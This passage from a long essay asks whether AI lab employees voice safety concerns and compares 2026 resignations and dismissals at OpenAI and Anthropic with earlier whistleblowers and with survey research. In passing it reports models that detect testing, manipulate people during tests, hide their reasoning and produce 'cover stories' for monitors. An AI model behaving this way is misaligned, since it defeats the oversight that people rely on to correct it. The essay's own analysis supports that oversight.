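But Coxon still owned shares in OpenAI. He had worked there for more than two and a half years, during which OpenAI had let staff sell shares. Nobody has reported what his shares were worth or whether he had sold any. Age is a poor guide to how much money people at AI labs have. Coxon may already have been financially secure at 27, which would have been very unusual for a tobacco or drug-company scientist of that age.

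The OpenAI shares also complicate his statement that he no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He said this to answer the suspicion that talk of extinction is a way to advertise how powerful the products are. The answer is fair for Anthropic, but he still had a stake in OpenAI's value, and he criticised OpenAI at least as strongly.

It is much less clear when he became concerned. Mills says his breaking point was the combination of competitive pressure and models that were becoming harder to monitor. He said it was now "just a daily fact" that models can detect when researchers are testing them. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the Hugging Face attack also contributed to his decision. If the attack was decisive, he waited less than two months. If he was already worried at OpenAI, he waited longer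 and took a job at a second lab in the meantime, perhaps because he expected it to be safer.

### Evan Hubinger replies while still employed

Coxon's resignation differed from earlier ones in how people who stayed reacted. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, replied, "Jacob is correct here." (Alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend.) He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and was not clearly on track to get one.

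His remark about the plan was more useful to outsiders than his estimate of the risk of extinction. As the head of alignment research at a leading lab, he was one of the few people who knew how far the research had progressed, whereas anyone can have an opinion about extinction.

He also had much more to lose than Coxon if Anthropic had objected, but he may not have been defying the company. Amodei himself published an essay that September about pacing AI development, which Hubinger quoted when he wrote that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". Samuel Marks, who made the remark about senior employees being more concerned, also replied while employed.

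Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, writes that Hubinger had been working on these problems for almost a decade, since long before there was money in language models, so he can't have formed his concern late in his career and then revealed it. Many safety researchers, like him, joined AI labs because they were already worried, as Frances Haugen was when she joined Facebook. For them, the interesting delay is between learning something specific inside the lab and telling outsiders about it.

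### Joe Benton and David Robinson

Joe Benton, who had worked for Hubinger on Anthropic's safety team, left about two weeks before he published his essay on 11 September. He had planned to explain his decision later, but wrote that Coxon's resignation "made me want to say more now".

Benton criticized the whole industry, arguing that competition pushes every company to invest too little in safety. Anthropic's models had manipulated people on the internet during tests, and he thought the company had avoided an incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack partly through luck. Many of his former colleagues were "terrified" of the systems they were building. They felt they could either stop and let less conscientious people replace them, or carry on and risk taking part in enormous harm. In a letter the following month, Yoshua Bengio urged people in that position to leave.

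Benton wanted companies to disclose more about how fast their models were improving, report accidents and near misses, and let independent assessors check their safety practices. He was about to join METR, a non-profit that does such assessments, so he had a professional interest in independent assessment. He may just as well have taken the job because he already supported it.

David Robinson was more senior than Benton or Coxon, and had been at OpenAI for three and a half years when he resigned. He had led the writing of the safety reports for 12 product launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay for The Atlantic on 3 October, he wrote that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough" and called for the kind of rigour used at nuclear plants.

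Robinson objected to OpenAI's practice of releasing a product, looking for problems and improving its safeguards in response. He wrote that this approach "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures were getting bigger as the systems became more capable. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) reports that he pointed to the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI responded that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

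Of the people who left in 2026, Robinson comes closest to the stereotype of the insider who speaks after a long career. But he had been at OpenAI only three and a half years when he described himself as "among the longest-tenured employees at the company." If his shares followed the usual four-year schedule, most of his first grant would have vested by then. His timing is consistent with waiting for the money, but so is almost any departure after that long. He had been writing OpenAI's safety reports for years, so he may also have raised his objections internally, as Sophie Zhang did at Facebook. Comparing his drafts with the published reports would show whether he had.

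### OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers

On 1 October, two days before Robinson's essay, OpenAI announced that it had parted ways with three employees. It did not name them, but the Wall Street Journal identified them as Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang.

All three had spoken publicly about AI risk in the weeks before. On 10 September Balesni posted that he worked at OpenAI and thought AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. The next day, as people speculated about why lab employees were talking so freely, Korbak wrote that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy that he was allowed to say so. Wang responded to Coxon's resignation by warning about the dangers of AI that improves itself. According to the three researchers' joint letter, she had also coined the term "pacing", which the July letter made popular.

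OpenAI told CBS News that three researchers it had parted ways with had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (*OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). It said its investigation had found a pattern of misconduct. In an internal memo that OpenAI shared with NPR, an unnamed research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

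The researchers gave different accounts of what OpenAI had told each of them:

- **Korbak** was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He said that the company told him, verbally and without details, that it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
- **Balesni** had also worked on the investigation. He said OpenAI no longer trusted him because he talked too much to outside safety organisations, and that it implied he had leaked intellectual property. He denied this and called the stated reason a pretext.
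- **Wang**, a programme manager on the safety team, said the reason was that she had opened an executive's email. OpenAI had given her access for recruiting, and she had asked the IT department to remove it, but it had not done so. She said that when she clicked on a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

In their joint letter published on 8 October, the three said they did not believe they had exceeded the mandates of their jobs. Balesni had been trying to get several companies to agree not to build models whose reasoning people can't monitor. Researchers check many models by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers, and some newer designs make this harder. The letter says he coordinated his effort with board members and executives, checked with his managers, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. The three also denied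 being the source of an article in The Information about the design of OpenAI's Astra model.

ABC News, in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), summarised their complaint as OpenAI putting corporate interests ahead of safety. The letter itself is milder. It praises the company's open culture and asks OpenAI to preserve it, keep its promise to admit outside auditors, and set out clearly how staff may work with them. OpenAI said it agreed with the recommendations.

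OpenAI's explanation was also unclear. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company said the three had committed several violations but did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI told NPR that the mishandling "went beyond" their work with an outside evaluation group, which implies that this work was part of it. Bloomberg reported that some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure, which a company could reasonably want to protect.

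Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reported on a letter of 29 October from 20 Democratic members of the House of Representatives to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. OpenAI had reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had turned on disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt. Greenblatt was then at Redwood Research, a safety organisation that had worked with METR on the Hugging Face investigation.

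Many people use disappearing messages for ordinary privacy, but they could also be a sign that someone was hiding a leak. Deleting the messages removes the evidence that could show which it was. The tobacco companies' memos survived for decades, but historians of AI labs may find that the most candid messages were deleted within a week.

The members of Congress asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal, which suggests that OpenAI had not explained this publicly. Until it does, outsiders can't tell whether the company punished a real breach of its rules, used a minor one as an excuse, or changed the rules afterward.

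The dismissals came three weeks after the posts, which looks suspicious, but OpenAI evidently tolerated a good deal of public criticism. Gao and Carroll had also expressed alarm under their own names while working there. Korbak and Balesni differed in how closely they worked with outside investigators. OpenAI may therefore have been enforcing a rule that employees could share opinions but not information. The researchers' main complaint is that nobody had told them where the line between the two was.

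They probably had no legal protection either way. Nolan quotes Charlie Bullock, the lawyer who co-wrote the analysis of AI whistleblower law, as saying that California protects people who raise a concern with the government or inside their company, but not those who take it to a private group or the press. Bullock withheld judgement on whether the dismissals were fair.

| Person | Position | Time at the company | What prompted the statement | Employment when speaking |
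|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon | Anthropic researcher, 27 | Four months | Race between labs; models harder to monitor | Resigning |
| Hubinger | Anthropic's head of alignment science | Unknown | Coxon's resignation | Current |
| Benton | Anthropic safety researcher | Unknown | Coxon's resignation | Left two weeks earlier |
| Robinson | Lead writer of OpenAI's safety reports | Three and a half years | Growing failures, including Hugging Face | Resigned |
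| Balesni, Korbak and Wang | OpenAI safety staff | Wang since 2025, others unknown | Debate after Coxon's resignation | Current, then dismissed |

Several of these statements responded to Coxon's, which suggests that some people speak more readily once somebody else has. Those statements are therefore not independent evidence of how many employees were worried.

### The employees who warned before the attack

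The letter from the House Democrats also described another warning, which may have been more important. Months before the Hugging Face attack, two OpenAI employees told executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move quickly so the models could ship on time, according to the letter, which cites the New York Times.

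The two employees warned internally about a specific danger, which then materialised. OpenAI did not mention the warnings when it replied in August to an earlier letter from Greg Casar, the congressman who led the October one. The employees haven't been publicly named, so we can't tell how senior they were. As with Matthew Lee at Lehman Brothers, the public learned of the concern only after the failure it might have prevented.

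On the day of the October letter, OpenAI said it had replayed the attack through its new monitoring system, which flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead. If so, better monitoring might well have caught it.

### Why AI researchers may have more bargaining power

A company can punish a critic with little harm to itself if the critic is easy to replace and would struggle to find another job. Jeffrey Wigand went from working at a tobacco company to teaching high school. The best AI researchers are much harder to replace and could find another job much more easily.

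Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, reports that the most sought-after AI researchers are scarce and that competition for them in 2025 pushed some pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars. Some researchers also get favourable vesting schedules, and the labs have let them criticise rivals and discuss the dangers of AI on X. An OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives have to prioritise safety and embrace regulation to keep these researchers.

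Moving between labs is also common. Coxon went from OpenAI to Anthropic, Korbak had worked at Anthropic before OpenAI, and Jan Leike, who publicly criticised OpenAI when he left in 2024, signed the July letter as an Anthropic employee. In Hirschman's terms, the threat of exit gives weight to voice. The threat is particularly strong when the researcher would take their skills to a competitor.

Employees told Curi that they had used this power to help move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. The company backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last minute, a bill on independent audits in California. Its president, Greg Brockman, dropped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticised. A source close to the Trump administration complained that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI.

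It is hard to tell how much of this the researchers achieved. OpenAI said it bases its policies on what it sees in its own technology. Public opinion was also turning against AI, and executives who expected regulation anyway had reasons to help shape it. Angry officials may have blamed researchers for decisions that management would have made without them.

The bargaining power is also unevenly spread. Curi is writing about a small elite whom the labs need to build better models. A programme manager or a writer of safety reports is probably easier to replace, and the October dismissals show that even specialists in monitoring AI could lose their jobs abruptly. Being hard to replace may protect a researcher who argues about policy, but not one whom the company suspects of sharing its secrets.

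Researchers' power is also unlikely to last if the July letter is right about where the technology is going. Once AI systems can do most AI research, companies will depend less on the people who do it now. If researchers wait to object until the danger is clearer, their employers may no longer need to listen to them.

### Private worries about unreleased models

Employees kept talking after the October dismissals, many of them anonymously. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe to release*, published on 24 November, Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates, who said many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful models.

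According to these sources, the models had been difficult or even impossible to contain in internal tests. Some hid their reasoning or produced a "cover story" to satisfy the people monitoring them. Some employees thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to keep the strongest models for internal use or to stop training new ones. Several felt that executives no longer understood how severe the risks were, and feared the executives would put profits first.

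OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us". Anthropic had already delayed the start of training for one recent model to improve security.

Mills writes "many employees" without giving a number, and people who talk to reporters are probably more worried than those who don't. She gives no ages, ranks or shareholdings, so her report can't show whether the worried employees were junior or senior, or whether they were waiting for shares to vest. Some of her sources may not have worked at either company.

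The article suggests that the July letter understated how worried some employees were. The letter asked for a way to slow down later, while some of Mills's sources wanted to stop training now. But extreme views alone don't explain why her sources wanted anonymity, because Hubinger, Gao and Balesni had all said alarming things under their own names. Her sources were also describing how unreleased models behaved, which labs treat as confidential, and OpenAI had dismissed three people over sensitive information less than two months earlier.

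Casar responded that the public deserved "to hear directly from these employees", according to Raw Story's *Horror spreads as AI staffers secretly terrified new models 'too dangerous'* (2026).

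## The cases compared, and what studies of whole workforces show

The insiders in the preceding cases differed widely in age and in how much they had to lose. The table describes each of them at the time they first took their concern outside the organisation. The delays are approximate because many depend on the person's own account of when the concern formed.

| Person | Age | Highest rank | Employment | Financial position | Internal voice | Disclosure delay |
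|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeNoble | Unknown | Laboratory scientist | Pushed out, in a new job | Salaried | Yes | Under 3 years |
| Wigand | 51 | Vice-president | Dismissed | On severance pay | Yes | Just over 4 years |
| Farone | About 53 | Director | Dismissed | Owned a business | Partly | Months or 17 years, depending on the concern |
| Graham | Unknown | Associate director | Current | Needed his salary | Yes | Nearly 4 years |
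| Buse | Unknown | Professor | Current | Salaried, with company fees | Yes | A few months |
| Scolnick | – | Head of research | Left in 2002 | Unknown | Yes | Never volunteered it |
| Lee | Unknown | Senior vice-president | Dismissed | Unknown | Yes | Examiner published it after 22 months |
| Reed | 69 | Chief executive | Retired | Rich | Unknown | Probably months |
| Weill | 79 | Chief executive | Retired | Rich | Unknown | Up to 2½ years |
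| Parker | 37 | President | Left 12 years earlier | Billionaire | Unknown | Up to 12 years |
| Harris | About 30 | Designer | Current | Salaried, had sold a start-up | Yes | About 2 years |
| Zhang | Unknown | Data scientist | Dismissed | Refused $64,000 | Yes | About 2 years |
| Haugen | 36 or 37 | Product manager | Current | Comfortable savings | Little documented | Under a month, to a reporter |
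| Wynn-Williams | Unknown | Director | Dismissed | Had lost her unvested shares | Yes | 7 to 10 years |
| Hinton | 75 | Vice-president | Current | Secure | Yes, date unknown | Up to a year |
| Bengio | 59 | Professor | Current | Salaried | No employer to tell | A few months |
| Kokotajlo | 31 | Researcher | Resigned | Risked about 85% of his family's wealth | Yes | About a year |
| Coxon | 27 | Researcher | Resigning | Held OpenAI shares | Unknown | Under 2 months, possibly longer |

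Most of them complained internally. The three richest, Reed, Weill and Parker, are among the few not known to have done so, although Reed and Weill ran their bank and could have changed it without complaining to anyone.

Most had also left or were leaving when they spoke. Employers had pushed out six of the eleven who had gone, so this supports the strong claim less than it seems to. These six did not choose a safe moment to leave, and some may have been dismissed as punishment for complaining.

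Age and money are poor predictors of when these insiders spoke up. Five of the eleven people whose ages are known were under 40. Parker, who had a fortune, waited up to 12 years, while Kokotajlo waited about a year with most of his family's money at stake. Wynn-Williams had one of the longest delays and was bound by a contract for most of it.

But these 18 people are in the table because somebody wrote about them. To find out whether career stage affects who speaks, researchers have to question whole workforces, including the people who saw something and kept quiet.

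### What people say they would do

The standard summary of the older research is *Whistleblowing in Organizations* (Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran, 2005), a meta-analysis that pooled 193 correlations from 26 samples covering 18,781 people.

They had a theoretical reason to expect career stage to matter. They argued, in a passage quoted in *Blowing Whistles on Transnational Social Media*, that older, longer-serving and higher-ranking employees are more likely to have "the commitment and power" to use voice instead of leaving. This is nearly the opposite of the strong claim. It predicts that senior people will speak up while still in the job, because they care about the organisation and expect it to listen.

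They found that the characteristics of the person, the workplace and the wrongdoing were all more strongly related to whether people said they would report than to whether they had done so. This is mainly a reason for caution about the evidence, because many studies ask participants how they would respond to an imaginary scandal. Senior managers who say they would report it may be describing how they would like to act.

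Dungan, Young and Waytz (2019) note in *The power of moral concerns in predicting whistleblowing decisions* that people claim they would blow the whistle much more often than they do. They cite an experiment in which only 9.4% of participants blew the whistle when they had a real opportunity.

In *Intention without action*, Oelrich (2021) complained that scholars kept repeating the worry about imaginary scenarios but had made no progress on it since the 2005 meta-analysis. Fischer's (2024) review of the field, *The role of personality in whistleblowing*, gives three examples of circumstances that increase reporting: more serious wrongdoing, larger financial rewards and a workplace that approves of reporting. All three could affect a new recruit as much as a veteran.

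### What US federal employees did

The Merit Systems Protection Board, a US agency that hears civil servants' appeals, has repeatedly surveyed federal employees about wrongdoing. It asks whether they have personally seen illegal or wasteful activity in the past year and, if so, whom they told.

A total of 42,020 employees responded in 2010, and 3,770 of them said they had seen something to report. Dungan and colleagues found that about 47% of these observers told a manager, an inspector or someone else with the authority to act, and 35% told nobody. Most of the others told only friends, relatives or colleagues.

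Only 359 went beyond their managers and their agency's inspector general, for example to a union, the police or Congress, and 272 of them had also reported internally. Very few people went to the press, even among those who reported. In the board's own report on the survey, *Blowing The Whistle* (2011), 0.6% of observers said they had told the news media, compared with 33% who had told their immediate supervisor.

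The survey also recorded rank and years of service, which makes it one of the best available tests of whether career stage affects reporting. In a supplementary analysis, Dungan and colleagues compared observers who had told someone in authority with those who had told nobody. They controlled for 14 other factors, including job satisfaction, fear of reprisal and doubts about the evidence.

Years of service made no detectable difference to whether people reported. The odds ratio for each step up the length-of-service scale was 0.99, with a plausible range of 0.96 to 1.02, where 1 means no effect. Each step up in rank, from non-supervisor to executive, raised the odds of reporting slightly, multiplying them by 1.09. About 57% of the people in this comparison had reported, so one promotion would raise a typical person's chance to about 59%.

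Everyone in the comparison had already seen some wrongdoing, so senior people weren't slightly more likely to report simply because they see more of it. They may have had better evidence, felt safer, or expected their superiors to listen. The finding is fragile, since adding rank, education and years of service together did not significantly improve the researchers' predictions of who would report. The researchers note that earlier federal surveys had also found senior staff more likely to report, but a 2017 study by Kennedy and Anderson had found otherwise.

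Attitudes mattered more than career stage. Each one-point rise on a five-point scale of concern for other people multiplied the odds of reporting by about 1.3. Loyalty to colleagues and the organisation reduced the odds, as did doubts about whether the evidence was good enough. Geoffrey Hinton's reluctance to damage Google while he worked there is an example of such loyalty.

### Why the others kept quiet

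The most common reason for silence in these surveys was that reporting seemed pointless. In 1983, 69% of employees who knew of misconduct did not report it, according to GAO, the congressional watchdog. Of those who stayed silent, about 53% thought nothing would be done and 37% feared reprisal.

By 1992 half of observers were reporting to someone in a position to act. But the U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board's *Whistleblowing in the Federal Government* (1993) found that the rest gave much the same reasons as before for not doing so. Fifty-nine percent thought nothing would be done, 33% feared retaliation, 15% thought they lacked evidence, and 14% didn't know whom to tell.

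The strong claim leaves out this sense of futility. Someone who is safe from punishment can still say nothing because they expect their managers to ignore them. Tristan Harris's colleagues at Google could have come to expect this without seeing anyone punished, because managers welcomed his slides but changed little.

Reporting rates also varied widely with what people had seen. In 1992, 78% of those who had seen a danger to public health or safety reported it, compared with 35% of those who had seen someone use an official position for personal benefit. In 2010, 97% of all respondents said a threat to people's lives would be important in getting them to report, 90% said the same about whether anyone would correct the problem, and only 16% said so about a cash reward.

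The effect of fear is harder to measure than these answers suggest. In Dungan and colleagues' analysis, people who feared reprisal were less likely to say they would report wrongdoing in future, but no less likely to have reported wrongdoing they had already seen. Fear may affect what people do less than what they expect to do. But the survey asked about fear after people had decided whether to report, and anyone who became afraid because they had suffered for reporting would make fear seem less of a deterrent than it was. People who placed great importance on anonymity and protection from reprisal were also less likely to have reported, so self-protection probably kept some of them quiet.

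Retaliation was common, but less common than among well-known whistleblowers. In 2010, about 36% of those identified as the source of a report said they had suffered reprisals or threats, almost the same share as in 1992. More than half of those who reported said nobody had identified them. By contrast, most people in Beri and Baker's notable cases suffered retaliation, as did most of the named employees who exposed corporate fraud in the study by Dyck, Morse and Zingales. An insider who judges the risk from famous cases will probably overestimate it.

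The board found no sign that age or salary affected what happened to people identified as the source of a report, although it warned that the group was too small for reliable comparisons. If neither makes a difference, senior civil servants who feel safer may be mistaken.

Confidence in reporting can also collapse across a whole workforce. In late 2025, only 22.5% of federal employees were confident that they could report a suspected violation without retribution, according to the Partnership for Public Service (2026), a non-profit that ran its own survey after the government cancelled the official one. The official figure for 2024 was 71.9%, as *Federal workforce unhappy, disengaged, new survey finds* (2026) reports. FedManager's *Federal Workforce Morale Tumbles in New Survey as OPM Questions Data* cautions that the two surveys are not directly comparable, since about 11,000 people answered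 the new one and roughly 500,000 usually answer the old one, but a change in method is unlikely to explain a gap of nearly 50 percentage points. Employees had new political leadership by late 2025, while the typical employee's career stage can't have changed much in a year.

Civil servants are an imperfect guide to people in technology companies. They have legal protections that most private employees lack, and no shares to lose. Most of what they reported was waste, which is easier to establish than a forecast that a lawful product will do harm. The surveys also exclude people who had already left, so they can't show whether people speak more freely after they leave.

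### What happens when losing a job costs less

None of these surveys can show what would happen if the same employees had less to lose by speaking up. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) tested this in *The effect of retaliation costs on employee whistleblowing*, using changes in unemployment insurance. American states pay people who lose their jobs part of their former wages for a limited time, and sometimes raise these payments sharply. A large increase makes dismissal less costly for employees without making them older, more senior or closer to retirement.

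Employees filed more workplace safety complaints with the regulator after unemployment benefits increased, as we would expect if fear of losing their income keeps people quiet. The regulator also recorded more violations and imposed more penalties, which suggests that many of the extra complaints were justified.

Heese and Pérez-Cavazos found the effect mainly at firms where retaliation was more likely, judging by poor relations with employees and weak internal controls and monitoring. This makes other explanations less plausible. If benefit increases had merely coincided with more dangerous workplaces or busier inspectors, there would be less reason to expect complaints to rise mainly at these firms.

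This is the best evidence for the part of the strong claim that concerns money. It also shows that the sums don't have to be large. Unemployment benefits typically replace only part of a person's wages for about six months, which is far less than the fortunes in the stereotype. An employee with no savings may need only enough to cover the rent while looking for another job.

The study measured complaints at each workplace, not individual decisions, so it doesn't show whether younger or older employees responded more. It also can't show how an AI researcher would weigh several million dollars in shares against a worry about the future.

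Most federal employees said that a cash reward would not influence them, but in Dyck and colleagues' data, employees exposed a much larger share of frauds in healthcare, where rewards were often available, than in other industries. People may be unaware of how much money affects them, or unwilling to admit it.

### Physicists in 1945

Some insiders have warned about a technology while still building it, before anyone had used it. In June 1945 seven scientists at the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, part of the American project to build an atomic bomb, wrote the Franck Report. They argued against using the bomb in a surprise attack on Japan, which they thought would destroy trust between countries and set off a nuclear arms race. They proposed demonstrating it in an uninhabited place first.

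The committee's chairman, James Franck, was a 62-year-old Nobel laureate, but Glenn Seaborg, who had helped to discover plutonium, was 33. When Franck joined the project, he had insisted on being allowed to give senior officials his views if the United States was about to have a bomb before any other country. He took the report to Washington that June, but a panel of more prominent physicists, including Robert Oppenheimer, advised that no demonstration was likely to end the war.

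The physicist Leo Szilard, a member of Franck's committee, then organised a petition to President Truman. The final version, dated 17 July, the day after the first nuclear test, had 70 signatures, including his own. The signatories asked Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had refused to surrender after learning the terms in detail. Szilard sent the petition through official channels, and it did not reach Truman before the bombing of Hiroshima.

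Both documents are internal voice as defined here, since the scientists addressed the government that employed them. Wartime secrecy law made public disclosure a crime. But many of the scientists began campaigning in public within months of the war's end, and a censored version of the Franck Report appeared in print in 1946. In 1939, Szilard had urged the United States to start work on a bomb because he feared that Germany would build one. His concern about using the bomb on Japan grew as Germany was collapsing in 1945, so he had not spent years keeping that concern to himself.

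The laboratory also produced an early survey of a whole workforce. That July its director, Farrington Daniels, asked 150 of its scientists how the United States should use the bomb. Only 15% chose to use it in whatever way would be most effective militarily. The most popular option, with 46%, was a "military demonstration" in Japan followed by another chance to surrender. Some officials took that ambiguous phrase as support for bombing a city. But the other 39% wanted either a demonstration before any military use or to keep the bomb secret and not use it, which suggests that Szilard and Franck were far from alone.

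### Joseph Rotblat's two delays

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, went further and left the bomb project at Los Alamos in late 1944, aged 36. He had joined because he feared Germany would get the bomb first, and he left after learning that the Germans had given up trying. He published his reasons in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in August 1985, when he was 76.

Rotblat had been campaigning against nuclear weapons since soon after the war, though those two dates alone make him look like an extreme case of an insider who waited until old age. He signed the manifesto that Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein issued in 1955, and in 1957 he helped found the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed disarmament.

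For four decades he held back his account of why he left. By that account, he had agreed not to discuss his reasons with his colleagues, and the official explanation was that he was worried about his wife in Poland. The essay also described a dinner in March 1944 at which General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, said the project's real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union. That detail rests on a memory more than 40 years old. As with William Farone and cigarettes, measuring the delay in disclosure requires identifying which concern the person was withholding.

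### Biologists in 1974

Paul Berg and ten other scientists warned about genetic engineering even earlier in its development. In a letter published in *Science* in July 1974, they asked researchers around the world to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. They worried about giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics, the ability to make toxins, or genes from viruses that might cause cancer.

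The scientists were asking for a pause in their own work. Berg, a 48-year-old professor at Stanford, had led the first team to join DNA from two different viruses. Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, both in their late thirties, had shown the year before how to copy combined DNA in bacteria. Researchers largely observed the pause until February 1975, when attendees at a conference at Asilomar in California agreed on safety rules that let most of the work resume.

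A more junior scientist had helped to start the discussion. In 1971 Robert Pollack, a young researcher at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, heard that Berg's group planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into a kind of bacteria that lives in the human gut. The virus could cause tumours in rodents. Pollack telephoned Berg to object, and Berg, after consulting others, put off the experiment. Pollack's concern reached the public because Berg, who was more senior, listened and used his own standing to spread it.

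The biologists had less to lose financially than people at an AI company do today. They worked mostly at universities, and no genetic engineering industry existed yet. Boyer co-founded Genentech, one of the industry's first companies, two years after signing the letter. Signing did put their research at risk, but they might have found it harder to write the letter in 1980, when Genentech went public and made Boyer rich. Whether inventors voice concerns may therefore depend as much on how commercially developed their technology is as on how far along they are in their careers.

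Because the signatories warned early, they also had little evidence. The experiments turned out to be much less dangerous than they had feared, and governments later relaxed the rules. An insider who waits for better evidence will sometimes avoid a false alarm.

### Age, rank, departure or money

Money is the best supported of the four measures of career stage. It is the only one for which researchers have studied a change in what employees stood to lose while their age and rank stayed much the same. The study of rank-and-file stock options also suggests that money matters, although it can't prove that the options kept anyone silent.

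The evidence supports the narrower idea that people speak more readily when they can afford to lose their jobs. It doesn't show that they wait until they are rich, and the wealthiest people in the table were not quick to speak. Once someone has enough to live on, more wealth may make little difference, and pride in their work or loyalty to old colleagues can still keep them quiet.

Rank comes second, but its effect is small and disputed. Long service has no detectable effect among federal employees, and there is little evidence that age is a separate cause. The biologists and physicists who warned early ranged in age from their early thirties to their sixties.

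The effect of leaving a job is the hardest to judge. Most of the people in the table had left, but surveys of current employees can't measure that effect, and most of Beri and Baker's whistleblowers first reported while still employed. Leaving probably affects whom people tell more than whether they tell anyone, because an employee can go to a manager, while a former employee who still wants to be heard usually has to go outside the organization.

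## What public warnings reveal about undisclosed concerns in AI labs

The surveys of US federal employees counted people who had seen wrongdoing and told nobody. At AI labs, outsiders can count only the people who warn in public and must guess how many others share their concern.

### Why counting warnings isn't enough

The number of warnings from a group depends on three things:

**Warnings = size of the group × share who are concerned × chance that a concerned person speaks publicly**

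Outsiders can usually estimate the size of the group. With the number of public warnings, they can then work out what share of insiders are concerned and speak out, but not what share are concerned. A handful of warnings could mean that a few people are concerned and most of them speak out, or that many are concerned and most stay quiet.

Suppose a lab has 1,000 junior and 100 senior employees, and three people from each group warn the public. Seniors are then ten times as likely as juniors to warn. That could be because they can more easily bear the consequences of speaking, as the strong claim predicts, or because a larger share of them are worried, as Samuel Marks says of AI developers.

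| Explanation | Concerned juniors | Concerned seniors | Chance that a concerned person speaks | Concerned but silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seniors speak more readily | 300 (30%) | 30 (30%) | Juniors 1%, seniors 10% | 324 |
| Seniors are more concerned | 100 (10%) | 100 (all) | 3% for everyone | 194 |

Both explanations predict six warnings. Under the first, 297 juniors and 27 seniors are concerned but silent, so protecting junior staff would bring out the most undisclosed concerns. Under the second, 97 people in each group are silent, and every senior employee has a concern to share if a regulator asks.

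The six who spoke may be the only people concerned, or all 1,100 employees may be, so the warnings give only a minimum number of concerned people. Even that minimum can be too low, because some warnings go unnoticed. If reporters ignore two in three junior critics, three known warnings from juniors mean that nine juniors spoke. People who are silent in public may also be complaining loudly to their managers.

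The share of researchers who are concerned also depends on what counts as a concern. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* sorted 3,718 answers to an open question about what worried researchers. Malicious use by criminals or members of the public was the most common concern, at 10.6%, and most respondents were not preoccupied with apocalyptic scenarios. Yet when Grace and colleagues asked researchers directly how likely extinction or a similar disaster was, the median estimate was 5%. The two findings are compatible, since a researcher could give that estimate and still mention fraud first when asked an open question.

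### Asking people who are afraid to answer

An anonymous survey could estimate how many insiders are concerned. If 300 of the 1,000 juniors said they were, three public warnings would mean that about 1% of concerned juniors had spoken publicly. But people who fear dismissal may not trust that a survey is anonymous, especially senior staff, whose group is so small that a few details could identify them. Researchers have therefore developed survey methods that protect people even if their answers leak.

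One is the list experiment, which EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments* includes among the common designs. Researchers randomly split the staff in half. The first half sees, say, four harmless statements, and each person reports how many are true of them without saying which. The second half sees the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "I know of a serious danger that my company has not disclosed". If the first half averages 1.9 and the second 2.2, about 30% of staff agree with the sensitive statement.

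An individual's answer doesn't reveal which statements are true of them unless all five are or none are. But the method needs many respondents. With 50 seniors in each half, and answers that typically vary by about one statement, the margin of error would be almost 40 percentage points in either direction.

Randomised response uses chance to hide what each person thinks. Blair, Imai and Zhou (2015), in *Design and Analysis of the Randomized Response Technique*, describe respondents using something like a coin flip that the interviewer can't see. Suppose people who get heads must truthfully answer whether they are concerned, while people who get tails must say yes. Among 1,000 people, about 500 will say yes because of the coin. If 650 say yes, the other 150 come from the 500 who answered truthfully, so about 30% are concerned. A manager who saw one person's yes couldn't tell whether that person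 was concerned or had just flipped tails.

The coin also makes the result less precise. If all 1,000 juniors took part and 30% were concerned, the estimate would usually fall between 25% and 35%. For the 100 seniors, the range would be about 14% to 46%. *A Note on a Simple and Practical Randomized Response Framework* (Peeters, Lensvelt-Mulders and Lasthuizen, 2019) shows how to use the technique for quantities as well as yes-or-no questions, so a lab survey could ask how many undisclosed incidents someone knew about.

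Randomised response works only if people answer as the coin toss requires. John, Loewenstein and colleagues (2018) ran nine experiments, reported in *When and why randomized response techniques (fail to) elicit the truth*, and found that respondents worried that others would read an innocent yes as an admission. This worry could make the technique's estimates lower and less accurate than those from a direct question. At a lab, an unworried engineer whose coin toss required a yes might say no to avoid looking disloyal.

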